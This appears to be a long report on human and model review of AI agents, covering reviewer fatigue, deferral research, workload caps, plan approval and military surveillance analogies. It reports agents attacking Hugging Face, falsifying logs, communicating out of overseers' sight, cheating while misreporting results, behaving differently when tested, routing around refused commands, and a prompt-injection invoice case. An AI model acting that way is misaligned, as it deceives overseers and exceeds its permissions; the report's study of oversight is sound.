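
C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, but has a 60% chance of catching one in 45th place and a 20% chance of catching one in 65th place or later.

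| Capacity C | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At C = 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through when everything is escalated, and about 35 get through when 64% is escalated. Below 64%, the number rises again because the software itself passes too many dangerous actions.

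The result depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the actions. If the reviewer could always start with the highest-scoring actions, extra low-scoring ones would come last and couldn't cause a miss among the earlier ones. A team with a shared queue can sort it this way, but low-risk requests will then wait longer. A programmer whose agent stops at every permission prompt can't reorder the actions, because the agent hasn't proposed the next one yet.

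An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when software escalates 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who has sent 50 routine actions has a 40% chance of success. When it escalates 26%, the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has sent about 100.

The same curve changes which filter is best in the running example. A filter that flags 2,018 actions a day gives each of the 20 reviewers about 101. With C = 25 and harm spread evenly over the day, the reviewers would catch 55% of the harmful actions flagged, or about ten of 18. The stricter filter flags only 516 actions, about 26 per reviewer, and the reviewers would catch nearly all of the 16 harmful ones.

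None of this is evidence about real people, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no human reviewers. Turan says that the result follows directly from the assumption. One author also decided which actions counted as dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe.

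Real reviewers also make mistakes from the start. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands even early in a session, and a larger share later. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing agents' code, approvals rose over time while comments fell by 28%. These findings support the direction of Turan's result, but there is no good reason to think 64% is the right share for anybody.

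### Earlier research on when to ask a person

Turan claims no new mechanism and takes the main ideas from research on "learning to defer", which studies when a program should decide a case itself and when it should pass the case to a person. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treated this as a way to spend a fixed budget of human effort. Let S be the cases left to the algorithm and T the cases that people examine. The aim is to choose S, T and the effort kₓ spent on each case x in T so as to minimise

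Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over T, with Σ kₓ ≤ B

Here g is the algorithm's expected error, f is the human error after a given amount of effort, and B is the budget.

The study tested the idea on photographs of the eye that doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so doctors could skip those and several could review each harder one. Because the study used real doctors' diagnoses, it is better evidence than a simulation for the claim that reducing reviewers' load can improve the whole system.

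Later work made the limits on reviewers more realistic. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, gave each of nine simulated fraud analysts a maximum number of cases. Their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, modelled a reviewer who improves during a short warm-up and then tires. Their program tracked the reviewer's workload, so it could send a hard image to a fresh reviewer but leave the same image to the AI late in a session. It beat methods that ignored fatigue, but the tired experts were also simulated.

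*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies which social media posts should enter a crowded review queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the best threshold for consulting an expert depends on the backlog. An answer that is 90% likely to be right may be worth checking when the expert is free but not when 30 other answers are waiting. The second paper's model assumes that experts never make mistakes, so a long queue causes delays but not careless approvals.

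The reviewer's accuracy also matters. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated a reviewer who is right 70% of the time. A policy designed for a perfect reviewer escalated 44.0% of cases, while one that accounted for the reviewer's errors escalated 36.8% and cost about a fifth less. The second policy's final accuracy was still only 84%, so sending the reviewer fewer cases didn't make up for their mistakes.

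In most of this research, a case that doesn't go to a person gets the machine's answer. Turan's software similarly allows whatever it doesn't escalate. But an organisation can also protect reviewers from overload by automatically refusing an action or making the agent wait, although the agents then get less done.

### A maximum load for each reviewer

The most direct option is to cap each reviewer's workload. Reid and colleagues recommend setting the cap at the most work one reviewer can sustain in a given period, with separate caps for different levels of risk. If the workload exceeds the cap, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers.

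Suppose the organisation in the running example limits each reviewer to 50 flagged actions a day. The team can then handle 1,000 of the 2,018 actions that the filter flags each day, so the organisation has to halve the agents' output or hire 20 more reviewers. If reviewers tire as in Turan's simulation with C = 25, they will catch 87% of the flagged harm instead of 55%. With half the output, about two harmful actions a day will take effect instead of about ten, partly because the agents are doing half as much.

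A cap delays work unless the company hires more reviewers. Naito points out that, however fatigue affects reviewers, a cap also makes the company decide openly whose work waits, so people can object. Without a cap, an overloaded team keeps approving work while its review quietly gets worse.

Nobody seems to have tested a cap like this on teams that review agents, so its level would be a guess at first. A company could improve the guess by planting errors at different points in the day and checking when detection falls. A simple count of requests also doesn't reflect how demanding each one is. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, argues that the operator's available attention should help determine how risky a task is. Search, an Air Force test pilot who has flown one of the new autonomous combat aircraft, says one person can land only one drone at a time with a joystick but might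 manage hundreds on fixed patrols.

### Rotation and surge staff

A company could also move auditors to the approval queue when it gets busy, much as RAND's area crews would borrow analysts from slower work. The reviewers in the running example spend 67 of their 120 hours on flagged actions, so if they dropped the audit, they could handle nearly 80% more output from the agents. But on the days when the agents are busiest, the company would then stop checking what the filter misses.

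Rotation relies on the laboratory finding that a half-hour break can restore detection. If each person alternates half an hour of review with half an hour away from it, the company needs two people for every seat. They may be able to do other useful work during the break, but reading agents' logs may be nearly as tiring as approving the agents' requests.

How much a team would gain from breaks is unknown, because the reviewer never recovers in Turan's simulation and recovers only between sessions in Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

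### Handling reversible actions automatically

Organisations can also shorten the queue by letting software handle actions that can be undone. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to an automatic policy and have people decide on those that are irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact or directed outside the organisation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied software practitioners who said they had given up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. It suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for requests that are hard to reverse.

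This option adds little delay or labour, but it depends on knowing which actions are reversible, and that often isn't clear from the text of a command. For example, "git reset --hard" discards changes that a programmer hasn't yet saved in the project's history. It is harmless if there are none, but otherwise it can destroy a day's work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier now receives the state of the project before it evaluates such a command. In another case inside the company, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. Deleting the page afterwards wouldn't have helped if somebody had already copied it.

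People who see only an AI agent's command face the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" lets whatever code is in that script run.

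Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look safe. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which is easy to undo. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, whom the user has approved. A policy that judges one step at a time would probably allow both steps.

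Reviewers who never see routine actions may also gradually lose the skill to judge difficult ones. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping some decisions for people even when software could make them.

### Approving plans instead of single commands

A person can approve an agent's plan once and let software check that the agent follows it. Suppose the 100,000 daily actions in the running example belong to 1,000 tasks of 100 actions each. The 20 reviewers could then spend seven minutes on each plan and finish within their combined 120 hours.

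Anthropic reports that people reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, so they seem to engage more with plans, although many of the rejected plans may be safe. Refusing a plan at least rules out the whole approach. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several commands, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit.

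The drawback is that the reviewer loses control over what happens after approval. In the invoice example, the original plan could be good, because the agent reads the hidden instruction only after it has started. Someone or something still has to compare each important step with what the user allowed.

Hossain and colleagues tested how best to show a person that comparison. They divided 80 volunteers among four displays and asked each volunteer to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

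| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

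Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information by consequence brought a further gain, which could be due to chance, but the display arranged this way was quicker to use than the log.

Reviewing a request took about twice as long with the fullest display as with the plain prompt, so a reviewer using the fullest display could handle only 49% as many requests in the same time. That reviewer would catch 76% of the unsafe requests they saw, compared with 45% for a reviewer using plain prompts. They would stop at least as many unsafe requests overall if the 49% selected by the filter included at least 59% of the unsafe ones. A filter only slightly better than chance could achieve this, and with a good filter, reviewing fewer requests in more detail would be much safer than reviewing all of them with plain prompts.

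Results in practice may be less favourable, because unsafe requests are rarer in ordinary work and 12 decisions are too few to tire anybody. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the software behind that display blocked requests automatically, with no reviewer, it cut the unsafe effects that one agent caused from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### Limits set before deployment

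The most radical option is to take people out of individual decisions and have them set limits in advance. Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues for this approach to military AI in *Designing Lethal Decisions* (2026), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He gives the example of soldiers who know only that a threat is associated with a white van. When one appears, they might attack civilians or let an attacker through, and reducing one risk increases the other. Santoro thinks commanders should decide beforehand how much of each risk to accept and build that into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, without overriding single decisions.

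His strongest point is that a hurried person with no more information than the software is unlikely to correct it reliably. He asks why one tired operator would do better in a situation too unusual for a system trained on large amounts of data. Annett and Giordano (2026) similarly argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that a request to approve a specific strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have made important choices.

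Santoro gives no data, and his argument is weaker when the person knows something the software doesn't. An officer with a recent picture of a school playground can correct a target list on which the building is still marked as a military site. An operator can also wait when the system can't handle a new situation. Moving people to monitoring doesn't remove the problem of attention either, because people detect rare breakdowns less reliably the longer they watch for them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, takes the opposite view to Santoro's and calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill.

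Limits on an AI agent are easier to justify when they remove an ability it doesn't need. An agent that writes reports can do its job even if it can't delete the customer database, and then nobody has to review its requests to do so. But fixed limits also block useful work and can be slow to change. Search imagines an autonomous aircraft on patrol when one corner of its area closes. The aircraft may cut the corner in a way nobody expected, and under current guidance a fix could require a change to an aircraft manual or to Air Force-wide rules. He adds that if the service won't let such aircraft improvise, it should buy more ordinary drones.

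### Whether firms and commanders will accept slower output

Caps, waiting and narrow limits all reduce what agents can do, and the people in charge may refuse to accept that. ARI reports that the US defence secretary wants AI adoption at "wartime speed". Firms also have a commercial reason to resist. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product, and the customers who adopted auto mode may have been more productive anyway, but the figure shows what Anthropic expects customers to want.

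But two leading AI companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, both after the discovery that its agents had probably attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped further training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

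The pauses are good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that AI companies will never accept slower output. But they give little reason to think a company would slow down to protect its reviewers. The companies cited what agents had done and whether safeguards could contain them, and neither appears to have mentioned how many decisions its reviewers faced.

Reviewer capacity may still have contributed indirectly. One OpenAI team saw the unauthorised communication in May, but nobody at the company escalated it. Overload might explain this, but staff with plenty of time could also have missed the communication's importance. The public accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

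Routine decisions better show what firms do when review becomes a bottleneck. The software company whose code output tripled let more changes through without human review, and Anthropic made auto mode the default. Both reduced how many decisions people had to make without reducing output. A cap that only delayed low-priority agents on busy afternoons would disrupt work far less than a two-week pause, but a manager would have to accept the delay before anything had gone wrong.

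## Where AI agents differ from military sensors

The military evidence suggests that human reviewers miss more as the volume of data grows, and that the software choosing what they see makes mistakes nobody notices. AI agents differ from drones in ways that make human review more promising than this evidence suggests in some respects and less promising in others.

### An agent writes part of its own record

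A drone's camera records whatever its operator points it at. In an AI agent's log, software records the commands and results automatically, but the model writes the reasoning and the final summary. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning and summary relies on the agent's account of its own work.

That account can be wrong in the agent's favour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes running Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating. After reading what the model had written about them, peralice at first suspected that the grader was faulty. peralice then looked more closely at the code and found that the model had reported slightly different numbers from the ones it had used, and that the difference mattered.

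Agents can sometimes change the automatic part of the log as well, whereas a man digging beside a road can't edit a drone's video, even if he can hide from its camera. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In about 7% of them, the agent had altered the log so that it didn't match what happened. All the alterations METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

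The written reasoning is also becoming less informative, at least in one leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released in September, reports a drop in "monitorability", or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what it sees. OpenAI showed a second model Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and asked questions such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it saw only the reasoning, and generally when it saw both. It did better with Astra than with Sol when it saw only the actions.

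Most of the drop occurred because Astra writes less reasoning, sometimes almost none. Part of the gain on actions is real, since Astra's final answers more often mention what influenced them, but OpenAI attributes some of it to the monitor's mistakes about the older model. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often in tests, so being harder to monitor doesn't mean it behaves worse. But the flight recorder of written reasoning that Steve Tidwell proposed for agents would contain less useful evidence about Astra than about Sol.

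If anything, the military precedent understates how hard it is to review AI agents. Military analysts miss things even in video that nobody has tampered with, and reviewers of agents work from a record that the agent partly wrote. These reviewers should trust the commands the agent ran and the resulting files more than the agent's summary.

### Models that recognise tests

A company can also test how an agent behaves before giving it real work, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The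 newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

Many models also mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because it did this so often. The table gives recent rates from OpenAI, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) and cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The last quotes Anthropic's audit, which counts only cases where internal signs of awareness were linked to an action the model chose.

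| Setting | Model | Share showing awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Staged test of heeding warnings (Infobae) | Six OpenAI models | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Comparable real use (Infobae) | The same six | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Apollo Research's staged tests (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same tests, same reasoning effort (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Anthropic's automated audit (cheema) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
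| The same audit (cheema) | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

In the OpenAI study behind the first two rows, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, all six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well only while being tested. Models heeded the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. Infobae adds that the researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately.

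Fable 5.2 showed the more familiar pattern of cheating less when told it was being tested. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. But if awareness of being tested can make a model behave either better or worse, a company can't correct its test results by a fixed amount. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating the direction or size of the effect for Mythos 5.2.

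A model can also mistake real work for a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulated exercises while often reasoning that the environment might be simulated. This is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it is right that the environment is simulated. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

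This makes random checks of real work more valuable and staged tests of agents less valuable, because models seem to suspect a test much less often during real work. Planting errors still works for testing human reviewers, since they never see the agent's suspicions about the test and the agent never sees the planted errors. The method is riskier for companies that use models as reviewers, because a reviewing model might recognise planted transcripts as artificial and judge them differently from real ones.

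### How India hid a nuclear test site

Military targets also change their behaviour when they know somebody is watching. In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The US ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence, and India didn't go ahead. But the Indians had learned something about what the satellites could see. Before the tests of May 1998, engineers at the site worked mostly at night and returned their vehicles to the same places by morning. India exploded five devices, and US intelligence agencies gave no warning.

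The cameras worked, but staff at the Indian site they photographed knew when the satellites passed overhead, much as a model may know when it is being tested. Agents therefore differ from military targets in degree. India needed disciplined staff and had nearly two and a half years to prepare, whereas a model may recognise a test without being taught to, and every copy of the model can do the same.

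Pokhran also shows that using evidence can make later evidence harder to get. If developers penalise a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions misconduct, the model may learn to stop mentioning the misconduct while continuing to engage in it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, which makes the decline in monitorability harder to explain.

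### Replaying, pausing and undoing

AI agents are easier to oversee than battles in one respect, because someone can often stop an agent, restore its files and run the task again. An army can't repeat an ambush to find out whether a different commander would have done better.

OpenAI did something close to this with 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. It kept each earlier conversation fixed, had both Astra and Sol produce the next turn, and used another model to simulate their tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

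Replay can test the safeguards too. OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. The armed forces can run new detection software on old drone video, but the video can't show how the people in it would have reacted to a different decision.

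The replayed tasks are imperfect copies. When OpenAI had a model pick the real version of a task from a pair, the model picked Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness probably doesn't explain its better result.

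A bigger problem is that records of past incidents include only what somebody noticed. In the running example, agents take about 600 harmful actions a month, and the filter and the reviewers together stop 324 of them. A new filter could catch all 324 in a replay and still miss the other 276.

Undoing an agent's actions can also destroy evidence. Some of the agents that METR studied worked in environments that occasionally reset to an earlier state, which wiped recent parts of their transcripts but left the messages they had sent to other agents. A company that relies on resetting an agent's workspace therefore needs to keep the log elsewhere and protect anything outside the workspace by other means. OpenAI could shut down its agents, but that didn't reverse the break-in at Hugging Face.

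RAND wanted every urgent feed watched live because a missed ambush can't be undone. A programmer can usually reverse an agent's edits to a project, so the military lesson is considerably weaker for ordinary work.

### Models as reviewers

RAND calculated a need for 117,000 analysts because only people could watch the video, but a company can have models read everything its AI agents write. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. People respond at the end. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a second model to check actions before they run.

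METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was two million words, one person reading at 240 words a minute would need about 139 hours per transcript, or about 90 working years for all of them. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

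The quality of the agents' reviews was less impressive. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for altered logs found 96 transcripts but missed several that METR already knew about. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

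In two cases, long reasoning confused OpenAI's monitor about points such as whether a user had given approval before or after the code ran. The system OpenAI used to grade the replayed tasks has never raised a correct alarm at its top severity level outside staged tests. Perhaps nothing that serious has happened yet, but one would also expect this result if such events are extremely rare.

Reviewing models may also share the blind spots of the models they check. METR's reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second reviewing agent about the case,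 it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

METR had no evidence that either reviewer understated the problem on purpose, and it didn't compare Sol with another company's model. Li and colleagues made such a comparison on a simpler question, by having six models judge whether one another's transcripts of real use looked like tests. Models rated transcripts from their own family as test-like about as often as those from other families (0.50 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1), which suggests they didn't favour their own. But every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like, so judges from different companies shared a bias. Because the judges were looking for signs of testing rather than harm, this only suggests that a mixed panel of reviewers would share some mistakes.

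Shared mistakes make a second reviewer much less useful. Suppose that two models each catch a share s of harmful actions, and that ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always succeed and fail together. The share that both miss is

(1 − s)² + ρs(1 − s)

Suppose two models review the 20 harmful actions a day in the running example, and each catches 80% of them. Together they would miss 0.8 a day if their misses were independent and 2.4 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. If they always agreed, they would miss four, as many as one model alone. A company that measures each model separately won't know which figure applies. It has to give both models the same known harmful actions and count how many both miss.

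Cheap reviewers thus remove much of the staffing problem that worried the Air Force, but somebody still has to find out what the software misses, as when Project Maven's software failed to recognise tanks in snow.

### Harm spread across many actions

METR found that about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared system meant for software packages. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation. About 700 later joined the attack. Much of the earlier activity was agents asking questions, sharing findings and dividing up work, which would look harmless or even helpful in a log from agents that were allowed to cooperate.

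The case is only a partial example of harm that shows up just in the pattern. Many steps of the attack were plainly wrong, and a reviewer who knew that the agents were supposed to be isolated could have recognised the problem from a single message. But a reviewer who didn't know that rule would probably have let the message pass, and even one who did might not have guessed how many agents were involved.

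ISR analysts face the same difficulty when one camera shows a parked truck and another shows men carrying boxes two streets away. RAND recommended that video crews work like a television control room, with one shared display of all the relevant video and any other intelligence with a known location. This works because every feed has a place and a time, so an analyst can put the truck and the men on the same map.

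Agents' logs often lack such a map. METR had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and finished but not when it took each action, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To check how complete the transcripts were, METR searched them for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

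Random checks of single actions are poorly suited to catching this kind of harm. In the running example, reviewers can audit about 1.6% of the actions that the filter passes. If harm is visible only to someone who sees two particular actions together, the chance that both are in the sample is 0.016², or about one in 3,900. The sample would include more of a large group, such as about 1,100 of 70,000 messages. But if 20 reviewers each read 55 of those, they might never compare what they saw.

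The military experience is therefore more useful here than on most other points. RAND wanted crews to cover an area instead of a single aircraft, and a company could likewise make one reviewer responsible for any agent's actions involving the customer database. That reviewer would see fewer kinds of action but would be more likely to notice that 40 agents had all started reading the same table.

### How soon reviewers learn the truth

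A drone analyst who reports a man burying something may hear within the hour what the ground unit found. If the analyst doesn't report it, they may learn what was buried only if it explodes, or may never learn. Establishing what happened after a strike can take far longer. In Somalia, US forces had confirmed only a small share of the civilian deaths that Airwars counted.

Reviewers of AI agents can often find out sooner than military analysts whether something is wrong. Someone who doubts a command can open the file, run the code on a copy or ask the user what they meant, whereas an analyst in Kansas can't inspect the road in person. Software tests expose many faults within minutes, although a security hole can go unnoticed for as long as the unreported bomb.

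Feedback on the largest agent incident was slow. According to METR, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 11 July. On 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended, METR published findings that covered only part of what had happened. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full independent investigation of an incident like this to take weeks or months.

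Even when a company learns whether a decision was right, the reviewer who made it may not. In the running example, reviewers approve about 36 harmful actions in a five-day week. If the company later discovers a quarter of these and tells the reviewers who approved them, each of the 20 reviewers will hear about a mistake roughly once every two weeks. Showing each reviewer three planted errors a day would give them 15 immediate results a week, about 33 times as many. Late feedback on real mistakes is still worth collecting, because it can include kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.
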